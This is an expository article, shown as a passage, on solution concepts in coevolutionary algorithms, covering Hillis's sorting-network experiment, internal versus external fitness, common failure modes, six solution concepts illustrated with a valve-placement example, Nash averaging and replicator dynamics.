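# Solution concepts in coevolutionary algorithms and how they can differ from the designer's goal

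## Coevolutionary algorithms and the idea of a solution concept

A coevolutionary algorithm is a computer search method, loosely modelled on natural evolution, that scores each individual by how it fares with other individuals evolving at the same time. Researchers have used such algorithms to design sorting procedures, game players, simulated creatures and defences for computer networks. The method suits problems where nobody can write down a formula for how good a solution is, or where applying the formula would take far too long. Because the scores depend on which other individuals are present, they do not determine what the search should find. The designer has to specify that separately, with a rule called a solution concept. Coevolution also fails in several well-known ways, and it is often unclear whether the algorithm was searching for the wrong thing, searching badly for the right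 thing, or exploiting a flaw in its scoring rule.

### From fixed scores to evolving opponents

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of trial solutions, each stored as, for example, a string of numbers, and alternates between selection and variation. Selection gives each individual a score, called its fitness, and lets higher scorers leave more offspring. Variation makes the offspring differ from their parents through small random changes (mutation) and by combining pieces of two parents (recombination). After many generations, the population tends to consist of descendants of high scorers. The designer fixes the scoring function beforehand, so a given score means the same thing in every generation.

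Coevolution does not use a fixed fitness function. In *Rules of Engagement*, Cartlidge (2004) explains the attraction with tennis, where it is easier to count a player's victories than to define what makes a player good. The value of that count depends on the opponents. A fixed panel may be too weak or too strong to tell players apart, or it may have a quirk that a poor player can exploit, such as consisting entirely of right-handers. If the opponents evolve too, those with an exploitable quirk lose and drop out. But evolving the opponents does not stop them from all becoming too easy or too hard.

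An experiment on sorting networks brought the idea into problem-solving. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two positions in a list and swaps the entries if they are in the wrong order. Networks with fewer steps are more efficient. For lists of sixteen numbers, people had cut the best known total from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, first tried ordinary evolution. He ran populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, and let the better half reproduce. The best resulting network needed 65 steps, the same as the 1962 result.

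Hillis saw two causes. The population settled on a decent design that could not improve without first getting worse. And after a few generations almost every network sorted almost every sample list, so the tests no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones. He therefore evolved the lists as well. Each member of a second population, which he called parasites, was a group of 10 to 20 lists. Networks and parasites lived on a shared grid. A network's score depended on how well it sorted the lists at its grid location, and a parasite's score was the number of its lists that the network there failed to sort. Whenever a flawed design spread, parasites whose lists exposed the flaw scored well, and the design became less common.

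With parasites, the best network needed 61 steps, one more than the record. Hillis described the coevolving runs as consistently better and faster, but he reported only the single best network for each method. The coevolving runs could also continue for tens of thousands of generations, so the gap between 65 and 61 does not compare the methods at equal effort. It is still fair evidence that the parasites helped, because runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations and the coevolving runs did not.

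### Candidates, tests and two kinds of fitness

In the vocabulary the field has since adopted, Hillis's networks are candidates, individuals that the algorithm may return as a solution or as part of one. His lists are tests, which are used to evaluate candidates. An interaction function gives the outcome when a candidate meets a test. For this problem, Popovici (2017), in *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization*, writes it as a function M(s, t) that equals 1 if network s sorts list t and 0 if it does not. A table of all the outcomes, with a row for each candidate and a column for each test, contains all the information the problem provides about candidates' quality, but the algorithm only computes a small part of it.

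To see why the missing part matters, suppose there are three networks and four lists, but only lists 1 and 2 are in the current population.

| Network | List 1 | List 2 | List 3 | List 4 | Sorted, lists 1–2 | Sorted, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Selection will favour A, which sorts both lists at hand, although B sorts more lists overall. The internal fitness of a candidate s is its score against the individuals at hand, the sum of M(s, t) over the tests t now in play. Its external fitness is its quality by the designer's goal, which here is the sum of M(s, t) over every possible test, meaning all four lists. The individuals known at a given moment form the context, and a candidate that looks best in one context may not look best in a larger one.

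External fitness can be computed for networks that sort sixteen numbers. A network that sorts every sequence of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough. According to Cartlidge, Hillis did check the top network of each generation against the full set. External fitness is harder to compute for most problems. Popovici gives the example of placing valves in a water network so that it keeps working after damage. The number of possible damage patterns grows rapidly when several pipes can break together, and a hydraulic simulation of one pattern may take hours.

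Yo and de Jong (2019), in *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution*, measured how closely internal fitness tracks external fitness on a problem small enough to test exhaustively. The candidates were rules for deciding whether a row of nine cells contains more zeros or more ones. There are 512 possible tests, and the coevolving population held 64 of them at a time. The correlation between internal and external fitness began high, because randomly generated tests resemble a fair sample of all tests, and then fell as the tests evolved. In some generations of individual runs it was negative, meaning that candidates with higher internal fitness tended to have lower external fitness. Even so, coevolution made more progress than exhaustive testing for the same number of interactions, so internal fitness can evidently be useful even when it is a rather poor guide to external fitness. On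 a second problem, computing whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, exhaustive testing did better.

The usual progress chart, which plots fitness against time, therefore gives the designer very little information. The curve for the networks may rise because the networks have improved or because the lists have become easier.

### Rivals and partners

Hillis's set-up is competitive because a list succeeds when a network fails. In cooperative coevolution, the populations hold parts of one solution. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, describe the typical arrangement as several populations that each work on a separate piece of a larger problem. An individual's fitness then depends on how well the whole assembly performs when that individual is combined with partners from the other populations. The interaction function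 can take any number of participants, so the same framework covers both kinds. A competitive search for a sorting network returns a network and discards the lists, whereas a cooperative search returns a team.

### How coevolution goes wrong

Four failures recur in the literature, mostly in competitive settings. In cycling, a population repeatedly returns to kinds of individual it had abandoned. In forgetting, a population loses the ability to beat an opponent it could once beat. In disengagement, one side so outclasses the other that all individuals in a population get the same score, and selection cannot distinguish between them. In overspecialisation, individuals become more skilled against some opponents at the expense of their skill against others that matter.

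The problem itself can make these failures more likely. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), drawing on earlier work by Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack, links cycling to intransitivity, where A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, as in rock-paper-scissors. It links overspecialisation to problems with several objectives, and disengagement to problems that are inherently easier for one side. The failures also contribute to one another. During a cycle, a strong strategy may meet the opponents it does worst against, score badly and disappear, a distortion that *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) lists among the harms of cycling. *Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) suggests that both cycling and overspecialisation can be side effects of inaccurate evaluation.

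All of these words make sense only relative to a standard. Cartlidge points out that it makes little sense to call a wild species overspecialised, unless it goes extinct, because there is no goal in biology that the species has missed. An engineer does have a goal, but one who has never stated it exactly will have trouble saying whether a given run has failed, let alone why.

### What a solution concept fixes

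In Service's account, a solution concept specifies the form a solution takes and which things of that form count as solutions. A solution may be a single individual, a team with one member from each population, a set of candidates, or a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over individual strategies.

The outcomes in the table above allow three different answers, depending on the solution concept. If a solution is a network that sorts every list, there is none. If it is a network that sorts at least as many lists as any other, the solution is B. If it is the set of networks for which no other network does at least as well on every list and better on at least one, the solution is A and B together, because only A sorts list 1.

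Designers often choose a solution concept without noticing. A program must turn an individual's many outcomes into one score, and O'Reilly and colleagues note that it may use the average, maximum, minimum or median. Averaging favours candidates that do well overall, while taking the minimum favours candidates whose worst result is tolerable. The selection rule and the rule for picking the final answer also affect which concept the algorithm implements. The intended concept expresses what the designer wants, while the implemented concept is the one that results from the algorithm's evaluation, selection and output rules. A target mismatch occurs when the two differ.

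### Ficici's claim

Sevan Ficici made this distinction central to his doctoral thesis at Brandeis University, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2004). Yo and de Jong, whose paper appears to date from around 2007 although it went online later, cite the thesis for what they call the recent insight that the design of a coevolutionary system should begin with the desired solution concept. Before that, designers usually responded to a failure by treating the symptom, for example by adding an archive of old champions to counter cycling or a diversity bonus to counter overspecialisation. But a designer who does not know which answer would be correct cannot tell whether such a remedy brings the algorithm closer to it.

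According to Service, the thesis also led to two explanations for familiar failures. Some may come from implementing the wrong solution concept, so that the scoring and selection rules reward something other than what the designer wants. Others are to be expected even from a correct implementation if the concept is not monotonic, meaning that the reported answer can get worse as the algorithm learns more.

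The argument about monotonicity rests on a thought experiment in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution* (Ficici, 2005), about an algorithm that keeps and uses every behaviour it has ever discovered and reports its best solution from time to time. Ficici showed that whether the reports only improve, as one would expect, depends on the solution concept, and that the concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee it. Because the imagined algorithm never loses a behaviour, forgetting cannot explain a decline in its reported solutions.

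Service writes that earlier work "suggested" a link between failures and wrongly implemented solution concepts, and that it had "shown" the result about monotonicity. This difference in confidence seems right. The second is a mathematical result about solution concepts, while the first is a causal claim about actual algorithms. Supporting the causal claim takes evidence, in each case, that the implemented concept differed from the intended one and that the difference caused the failure.

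The two diagnoses require different fixes. Under a target mismatch, more computing time may only bring the algorithm closer to the wrong answer, and the designer has to change the scoring, selection or output rule. If the concept is not monotonic, correcting the code will not help, and the designer has to choose another concept or accept occasional setbacks. Neither diagnosis covers an algorithm that has a suitable goal but fails to reach it.

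A mismatch can also mislead researchers who aren't trying to optimise anything. Some economists use coevolution to simulate how people learn to play games, and then explain the results in economic terms, for example as a sign of bounded rationality (the limits on what real people can work out). These explanations can be wrong, because the results may come from the algorithm's selection rule. *A methodical framework for engineering co-evolution for simulating socio-economic game playing agents*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Birmingham, attributes such misreadings to neglect of the solution concept that the algorithm implements.

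### Is it gaming?

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. A target mismatch sounds similar, and some coevolutionary failures fit this definition closely. Cartlidge imagines two populations of chess players who meet in pairs and take turns playing White. A player can earn a good score by playing well, or by losing on purpose whenever it plays Black, because if its opponent does the same, each is sure to win half the games. The players then keep their scores without getting better at chess, and the arrangement can be difficult to escape.

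Another of Cartlidge's examples is less clear-cut. One population produces coin tosses and another guesses them. The intended outcome is a guesser that calls heads and tails equally often, but the guessers may instead split into two camps, one always saying heads and the other always saying tails. Against a balanced set of tosses, every guesser is right half the time, as at the intended outcome, yet an opponent that noticed a guesser's habit could beat it every time. If the designer wanted a single reliable guesser, this is a failure that the scores don't reveal. If the designer wanted a mixed strategy, an even split between the camps is the correct answer, and the designer need only pick a camp at random for each toss. Cartlidge allows that the population as a whole contains what a general strategy needs, though combining the pieces is far from trivial.

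So we cannot meaningfully accuse the coin guessers of gaming until we specify what form a solution takes. The accusation is stronger against the chess players, since no sensible goal for a chess program counts thrown games as success. But there too the algorithm only rewarded the results its designer had told it to reward, and it is not obvious whether calling this "gaming" adds anything to saying that the designer implemented the wrong solution concept.

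## Choosing the goal among six solution concepts

Engineers often word a goal so loosely that it fits several solution concepts. In Popovici's water network, they can afford only a few automatic valves, which close after a break to seal off the damaged pipes. They want the network to be as resilient as possible across many or all damage scenarios. That could mean the best average result over the scenarios or the best result in the worst scenario, and the best places for the valves may differ between the two.

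Service defines six solution concepts that coevolution researchers have used. To compare them, suppose there are four valve placements, A to D, and three kinds of damage, t1 to t3. A placement's score against each kind of damage is the number of buildings that still get water.

| Candidate | t1 | t2 | t3 | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
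| C | 0 | 2 | 9 | 3.67 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | 3 |

In the formulas below, M is again the interaction function, S is the set of candidates and T is the set of tests. The remarks about whether an answer exists assume both sets are finite.

### Concepts that pick a single candidate

The most demanding concept requires a candidate to be **best on every test at once**:

M(s, t) ≥ M(s′, t) for every s′ in S and every t in T.

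A designer who has such a candidate doesn't need to know which tests will matter in practice, but such a candidate may not exist. Here none does, because A is best on t1 and t2 but C is best on t3. Service says that many real problems are like this. When such a candidate does exist, it also has the highest average score and the highest minimum score, and only candidates with identical scores can share the Pareto set with it. The choice of concept therefore matters mainly when candidates that do better on some tests do worse on others.

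**Maximum expected outcome** picks the candidate with the largest value of

Σ p(t) · M(s, t), summed over all t in T,

where p(t) is the probability of meeting test t. If the three kinds of damage are equally likely, this is the plain average, and A wins with 6.67. An answer always exists, though several candidates may tie. The concept suits someone who will face many tests and can set good results against bad ones. On tests that a candidate simply passes or fails, with all tests equally likely, it amounts to counting passes. Service describes it, together with the version that uses unequal probabilities, as one of the most common concepts in the coevolution literature.

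**Maximin**, or the best worst case, picks the candidate with the largest value of

min M(s, t), taken over all t in T.

The answer is B, which keeps at least 4 buildings supplied whatever happens. Maximin also always has an answer. It suits a designer who wants a guarantee, for example when the pipes supply water for putting out fires and a total failure would be intolerable.

### Concepts that return a set, a mixture or a team

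One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The **Pareto-optimal set** contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates:

{s in S : no s′ in S dominates s}.

B dominates D, because it does better on t1 and equally well on t2 and t3. No candidate dominates A, B or C, so these three form the answer. The set is never empty. This solution concept suits a designer who hasn't yet decided how much each test should count, or who wants to see the available trade-offs first.

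A **Nash equilibrium** gives each player a strategy, possibly a mixed one, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. If α is the full list of strategies and gᵢ is player i's payoff, the condition is

E[gᵢ(α)] ≥ E[gᵢ(α with βᵢ in place of αᵢ)]

for every player i and every alternative strategy βᵢ. To apply this to the table, suppose a saboteur chooses the damage and wants as few buildings as possible to have water. This makes the situation a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

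*Concentration Tail-Bound Analysis of Coevolutionary and Bandit Learning Algorithms* (2024) gives a condition for an equilibrium without randomising, which in the notation used here is M(s, t\*) ≤ M(s\*, t\*) ≤ M(s\*, t) for all s and t. This means some entry must be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row. The table has no such entry, because the highest entries in the columns are A's two 10s and C's 9, and both rows also contain a 0. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* (2011) points out that a game may have zero, one or several equilibria of this kind, but John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies.

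To find the mixed equilibrium, let the engineers play A with probability p and C otherwise. The expected score is 10p on t1, 2 + 8p on t2 and 9(1 − p) on t3. The score on t2 is never below the score on t1, so the saboteur has no reason to use t2. Raising p helps on t1 and hurts on t3, so the guarantee is highest where the two are equal:

10p = 9(1 − p), which gives p = 9/19.

The engineers therefore play A with probability 9/19 and C with probability 10/19, and the value of the game is 90/19, or about 4.74. In equilibrium, the saboteur plays t1 with probability 9/19 and t3 with probability 10/19. Against this mix, A and C both average about 4.74, B averages 4 and D about 3.53, so the engineers cannot gain by switching to B or D.

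B has the best worst case but never appears in the equilibrium, because the mixture's expected scores on the three tests are 4.74, 5.79 and 4.74, all higher than the 4 that B guarantees. The mixture is only useful if the saboteur must act without knowing which placement the engineers drew. A saboteur who can inspect the pipes first will find either A or C and choose the damage that reduces its score to 0, so B's guarantee of 4 is then the best available. Even with secrecy, 4.74 is only an average, and a single attack may still leave every building dry.

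The sixth concept, the **best joint combination**, applies when the populations hold parts of one solution. Its answer is a team with one member from each population, chosen to maximise the shared score:

g(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ g(s′₁, …, s′ₙ) for every other possible team.

An answer always exists, and the designer wants the best complete design. If t1, t2 and t3 were pumps to pair with a valve layout, the best teams in the table would be A with t1 and A with t2.

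### What happens when the same test appears several times

The average depends on how often each test occurs. Suppose a list of damage scenarios contains extra copies of t3, perhaps because someone compiled it from overlapping sources. The averages change as follows.

| Copies of t3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.67 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

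With three copies, C wins by a wide margin and A drops level with B, although no placement has changed. The other answers stay the same. No candidate is best on every test, B has the best worst case, and A, B and C form the Pareto set. The engineers' equilibrium strategy and the value of 4.74 are also unchanged, because the saboteur can divide the 10/19 probability among the copies in any way without affecting anyone's expected score.

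Duplicated opponents have a similar effect. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three players who, as in rock-paper-scissors, each beat one rival and lose to the other, both about 99 per cent of the time. The three are equally strong, and averaging their results gives each a rating of 0. If a copy of the third player is added, the player who beats it rises to an average rating of 1.15 and the player who loses to it falls to −1.15. The paper's alternative, Nash averaging, scores everyone against an equilibrium mixture of players and leaves all the ratings at 0.

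Whether this immunity is desirable depends on why the copies are there. Ignoring them is better if t3 appears three times because of a clerical accident, but a water company should count them if that kind of damage happens three times as often. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that Nash averaging, by ignoring copies of tasks, gives the user no way to mark a task as important. Nash averaging may also judge candidates on just a few tasks even when plenty of data is available. In the four-candidate table, for example, the equilibrium gives t2 no weight, so raising A's score on t2 from 10 to 100 would not change the recommended mixture.

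*Deviation Ratings* (2025) calls this immunity clone invariance. It lets users include all their data without first removing repetitions, which is convenient when tasks measure overlapping skills. But according to the paper, an earlier extension of Nash averaging to games with more than two players, or without strictly opposed interests, does not guarantee clone invariance.

This issue matters more in a coevolutionary algorithm than with a fixed list of tests, because successful tests reproduce. If a designer averages over the current population, evolution sets the weight of each test, and these weights may have little to do with how often the tests occur in use.

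### The case for the expected outcome

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved simulated robots that chased or fled from one another. They chose expected outcome as their goal, meaning performance against all possible opponents. They rejected two alternatives, arguing that Nash solutions do not necessarily perform well, and that Pareto methods work only on deterministic problems and often involve more objectives than a practical search can handle.

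The table supports the objection to Nash equilibrium, at least when nobody is choosing the tests with hostile intent. If the three kinds of damage are equally likely, the equilibrium mixture averages about 5.09, while A averages 6.67. The engineers would give up almost a quarter of their expected result to protect against a saboteur who may not exist. But against a real saboteur, always choosing A would score 0, so the objection is weaker for a game player or a security system whose opponents will study it and adapt.

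A designer can apply Pareto methods to noisy problems by treating the expected score on each test as an objective, as the concept of expected outcome already does, so the claim that these methods need deterministic problems seems too strong. Noise does make candidates harder to compare, because one lucky trial on one test can make a bad candidate look undominated, and repeating trials takes more computing time.

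"All possible opponents" is also harder to define than it sounds. As Yo and de Jong note, the average score against all possible opponents is the same as the expected score against a randomly selected one only if every opponent is equally likely to be selected. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) treats the two as the same goal. For robots controlled by neural networks, "all possible opponents" would literally include every setting of the networks' weights, and most of those opponents would presumably be very weak. The same paper says that training against randomly generated opponents doesn't produce robots that can beat strong ones.

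Researchers who adopt this goal usually want competent opponents to count for more. When Simione and Nolfi rank robots in their main algorithm, they multiply the score against each opponent by that opponent's average success. This is sensible, but it makes the average a weighted one, and the weights change as the opponents improve. The concept is well defined only once the designer has chosen a probability for each opponent, and in competitive problems there may be no natural choice.

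An average also hides differences that a designer may care about. C and D in the table both average 3.67, but C supplies no buildings under t1, while D always supplies at least 3. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues argue that combining many outcomes into one number can make quite different solutions look equivalent. They propose describing each solution by a list of its results on tests of varying difficulty.

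### Too many Pareto solutions

The Pareto set avoids this loss of information, but it can become so large that it hardly narrows the choice. If scores on different tests are independent and random, without ties, the chance that one given candidate beats another on all n tests is 1 in 2ⁿ, or less than one in a million with 20 tests. Almost every candidate would then belong to the Pareto set. Real scores are seldom independent, since a good design tends to do well on many tests, but the problem still occurs in practice. *Supporting strategy selection in multiobjective decision problems under uncertainty and hidden requirements* describes picking one solution from a very large Pareto set as cumbersome, and proposes removing solutions that are not robust and keeping a small, varied selection of the rest.

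A result from 2004 partly answers Simione and Nolfi's complaint about the number of objectives. De Jong writes in *The challenge of accurate evaluation* that he and Jordan Pollack proved that a limited set of tests can give the same multi-objective evaluation as the complete set. In the table, whenever t2 gives one candidate a higher score than another, t1 does too, so a designer could drop t2 without changing which candidates dominate which. This makes Pareto methods more practical than the number of possible tests would suggest. But someone still has to find the informative tests, and the Pareto set may still be large if the remaining tests conflict with one another.

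Some members of the set may also be hard to justify once the designer does choose probabilities. B belongs to the Pareto set, yet no choice of probabilities for the three tests gives it the highest expected outcome. A beats B unless t3 has a probability of at least 0.6, in which case C beats B with an expected outcome of at least 5.4. A designer who will eventually average the outcomes therefore doesn't need B, but one who needs a guarantee needs a method that keeps it.

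### The caution of maximin

Maximin compares candidates only by their worst results. If A scored 3.9 on t3 instead of 0, it would still lose to B, even though it supplies 10 buildings instead of 4 in the other two cases. A new placement scoring 9, 9 and 4 would dominate B, but both would count as maximin solutions because their worst scores are equal. To break such ties, the designer needs an additional rule, such as preferring the higher average.

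The choice of which tests to allow becomes critical, because one careless entry can ruin a maximin comparison. Suppose the list includes damage that destroys every pump. Every placement then has a worst score of 0, and maximin cannot distinguish between them. The Nash equilibrium cannot either, since the saboteur can always destroy every pump, whatever the engineers do. The averages all fall but still rank the placements in the same order, and the Pareto set is unaffected. A designer who uses maximin therefore has to decide which tests are possible and relevant, rather than estimate how likely each one is, as averages require.

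Pass-or-fail tests cause a related difficulty for maximin. A sorting network that fails on one list gets the same worst score, 0, as one that fails on thousands. Maximin can therefore distinguish a perfect network from an imperfect one, but it cannot rank imperfect networks by how close they are to perfect.

### Several equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same value, so having several matters little to a player who only wants that guarantee, but more to someone who wants to interpret the answer. Balduzzi and colleagues select the equilibrium with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that spreads probability most evenly. They show that this equilibrium is unique in the symmetric zero-sum games they use for ranking. With three copies of a player, for example, each copy would get a third of the probability.

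They call equilibrium "a harsh master" because it takes an adversarial view, and they acknowledge that it removes control from users who may have good reasons to weight the tests differently. It can also change abruptly. In one of their three-player examples, a tiny change in the scores moves the equilibrium from an even split between two players to complete reliance on one. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because they also prove that after a small change in the scores, the old mixture can be beaten only by a small margin.

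Outside zero-sum games, the choice of equilibrium can determine how well everyone does. In a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat indefinitely, anything from no cooperation to full cooperation can be an equilibrium, provided the players care enough about future rounds. One way to choose is to discard any equilibrium that another dominates, meaning that some player does better under the other one and nobody does worse. *Exploiting Agent and Type Independence in Collaborative Graphical Bayesian Games* calls the rest Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, but notes that they need not be Pareto-optimal among all possible outcomes. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, although both would do better if both cooperated.

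A designer who asks for "a Nash equilibrium" may therefore leave much of the goal open. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Computing Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a coevolutionary algorithm for games with several stages. It recommends evolutionary methods because they place few restrictions on the number of players or the form of their objectives, whereas many mathematical methods work only for particular kinds of game. Specifying which equilibrium would be acceptable is more important in such general games.

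### Turning a practical wish into a concept

For the water network, Popovici offers the average, the total, the worst case and Pareto dominance as possible meanings of "as good as possible" resilience. The average and the total always select the same placements, since every placement faces the same number of damage scenarios. The choice among the rest depends on facts about the network that are not in the resilience formula. If most damage is ordinary leaks and the company has records of where they occur, the expected outcome is a natural goal, with the recorded frequencies as probabilities. If the same pipes cool equipment that a single interruption would ruin, the company may prefer the best worst case over a realistic list of breaks. If several departments disagree about which buildings matter, a Pareto set lets them see what they would give up with each compromise.

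A Nash equilibrium would be an awkward choice here even with a saboteur, because valves stay in place once installed. A randomly chosen placement protects the network only while it remains secret. Mixed strategies make more sense for a patrol that can take a new route every night or a program that can draw a new strategy before each game.

Service's own application was protecting an electric power grid. He wanted to strengthen it against a wide variety of faults that take little effort to cause and have a large impact. "Wide variety" suggests using an average or a count of the faults withstood, while "large impact" suggests using the worst case. An engineer given this brief would have to ask which should take priority when they conflict.

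Sorting networks look simpler, because the goal is a network with a given number of steps that sorts every sequence. Popovici calls this a search for an element with a particular property, then restates it as maximising the number of sequences sorted. The two versions have the same answers if a perfect network exists, but if none does, as with the three networks compared earlier, only the restated version has an answer. That answer may be useful as an intermediate step in the search, but it is not a working sorter. A designer may be able to confirm that a sorting network is perfect and stop searching, whereas the water engineers would not recognise the best valve placement if they found it, so in practice they settle for the highest value they can get.

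Popovici applies the same restatement to programs that learn from examples. Ideally, a program that labels photographs by whether they contain a balloon would always be right. Nobody expects that, so the working goal becomes to maximize the number of correct labels.

Her last example, predicting the local shapes into which a protein chain folds, shows that the interaction function needs as much thought as the solution concept. A prediction could score 1 only if the whole sequence of shapes is right, or it could earn partial credit for each correct position. Suppose the solution concept is the highest total score over two proteins. One program gets one protein entirely right and half the positions right in the other, while a second program gets 90 per cent of the positions right in both. The first program wins by 1 to 0 with all-or-nothing scoring, but the second wins by 1.8 to 1.5 with partial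 credit.

Changing the units of a test can also change the answer. Doubling every score on t3 in the four-candidate table would give A and C the same average, as adding a second copy of t3 did. The maximin and Nash answers can also change when one test is rescaled, because both concepts compare scores across tests. The Pareto set and the set of candidates that are best on every test stay the same, because they depend only on the order of the candidates within each test. Before averaging results in litres, minutes and numbers of buildings, a designer has to decide how much a unit of each is worth relative to the others, and this decision is part of the goal.

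## Finding out which goal ordinary selection pursues

A designer who has settled on a solution concept still has to check that the program implements it. The description in a manual or a paper is weak evidence, but five questions about the code usually settle the matter:

1. Who meets whom? A candidate may meet every test in the current population, a random sample of them, its neighbours on a grid (as in Hillis's experiment) or only the best test of the previous generation. The answer determines how much each test counts.
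2. How does the program combine a candidate's outcomes? An average suggests expected outcome, a minimum suggests maximin, and a test-by-test comparison suggests the Pareto set.
3. How does selection use the combined score? Some rules respond to the size of the differences between scores, while others use only the order.
4. What earns a test its offspring? Tests may reproduce for defeating candidates, or for telling better candidates from worse ones.
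5. What does the program return? It may return one champion, the proportions in the final population, or a stored set of individuals.

Sampling the tests can change the goal that a scoring rule pursues. Suppose a program scores each candidate by its worst result, which looks like maximin, but uses only five randomly chosen tests. If 2 per cent of all tests defeat a candidate, a sample of five includes one of them only about 10 per cent of the time, and even a sample of fifty misses them about 36 per cent of the time. Selection then favours candidates whose weaknesses are rare, even though their worst case may be disastrous. Test-by-test comparison has a similar limit. Noble, in *Co-evolutionary Design II*, a lecture at the University of Leeds, points out that computing the Pareto set over all strategies is infeasible. A program can find the set for each generation instead, but this gives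 only a noisy and partial view of the full table of outcomes.

*Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (Richter, 2014) describes a fairly typical set-up to which the questions apply. It has two populations of 24. Each individual meets 12 random members of the other population, and its score is the share it beats. Selection repeatedly takes two individuals and lets the higher scorer reproduce. So the program averages over a sample of current opponents, uses only the order of the scores, and rewards both sides for winning. Richter wanted to study the scores rather than obtain a solution, so the last question does not arise.

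### Averaging over a changing population

Averaging appears to implement maximum expected outcome. Let q(t) be the share of the current test population that consists of copies of test t. A candidate that meets the whole population gets the average score

f(s) = Σ q(t) · M(s, t), summed over all t in T.

This is the formula for expected outcome, except that it uses the weights q, which evolution keeps changing, instead of the designer's weights p. Sampling the tests at random makes the score noisier but doesn't change its average.

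The valve placements compared earlier show how q can change. Suppose the kinds of damage evolve too, and reproduce when they leave many buildings dry. While placement A is common, t3 spreads because A supplies nobody under t3. Once t3 is common, C has the highest average and displaces A. But C supplies nobody under t1, so t1 spreads and A recovers. In every generation the program correctly favours the placement with the best average against the current damage, but this need not bring it closer to the placement with the best average against the damage the water company expects.

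The scores can also stop matching external fitness even when the same candidate stays best throughout. In one of Richter's games, each individual has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, and the better individual always wins. If the opponents' qualities are spread evenly over that range, an individual of quality 0.6 beats 60 per cent of them, so its internal and external fitness match. Once every opponent is better than 0.7, that individual beats none of them and gets the same score as an individual of quality 0.3.

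### The infinite-population model

To find out where such a process might settle, theorists use a model that leaves out most details of a real program. *Truncation selection and payoff distributions applied to the replicator equation* lists its simplifications: the population is infinite, all individuals are equally likely to meet each other, reproduction is asexual, each individual's number of offspring is proportional to its payoff, and only average payoffs matter.

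Let xᵢ be the share of the population that plays strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the population as a whole. Then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation, and theorists call the behaviour it produces replicator dynamics. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. At a fixed point the shares stop changing, so all the strategies present earn the same. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no absent strategy would earn more than those present. Every equilibrium in which all players use the same mix of strategies is therefore a fixed point, but some fixed points are not equilibria, because a strategy with a share of zero cannot grow however much it would earn.

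Hawk–Dove, a standard game about fighting over a resource, shows the difference. Hawks fight, while Doves share with each other and retreat from Hawks.

| Payoff to | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If h is the share of Hawks, a Hawk earns −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h on average, and a Dove earns 1 − h. The Hawk's advantage is 1 − 2h, so the replicator equation becomes

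dh/dt = h(1 − h)(1 − 2h).

The population has fixed points at h = 0, h = 1/2 and h = 1. A population of Doves stays as it is only because it contains no Hawks, since a single Hawk would earn 2 while the Doves earn 1. Likewise, a single Dove among Hawks would earn 0 while the Hawks earn −1. Only the even split is an equilibrium, and the population moves towards it from any other mixture because whichever strategy is in the minority earns more.

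Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005), in *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, state that all attractors of this model are Nash equilibria. An attractor is a state that the population approaches when it starts nearby. Not every Nash equilibrium is an attractor. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, equal shares of the three strategies form an equilibrium, but a population that starts elsewhere circles around it without getting closer. Mendoza-Palacios and Hernández-Lerma (2024), in *Evolutionary Games and the Replicator Dynamics*, relate stability to Nash equilibria in a more general setting that includes strategies that vary continuously.

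The same program can thus be described as searching for the highest expected outcome against the current population, based on its scoring rule, or for a Nash equilibrium, based on where the population settles. Both descriptions are right for Hawk–Dove, because at the even split no individual can improve its expected outcome by changing type. But the equilibrium is the mix of Hawks and Doves, so a program that returns only its top scorer doesn't return the equilibrium. It returns a Hawk or a Dove more or less by chance, since both earn 0.5 at the even split.

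### Who meets whom, and how many there are

Changing the pairing rule can change the outcome even if the payoffs stay the same. Suppose there are two populations, with Hawk shares x and y, and individuals meet only members of the other population. The equations are then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

An even split in both populations is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. If y falls slightly below one half, Hawks score higher than Doves in the first population, so x rises. Hawks in the second population then score lower, so y falls further. One population ends up all Hawks and the other all Doves.

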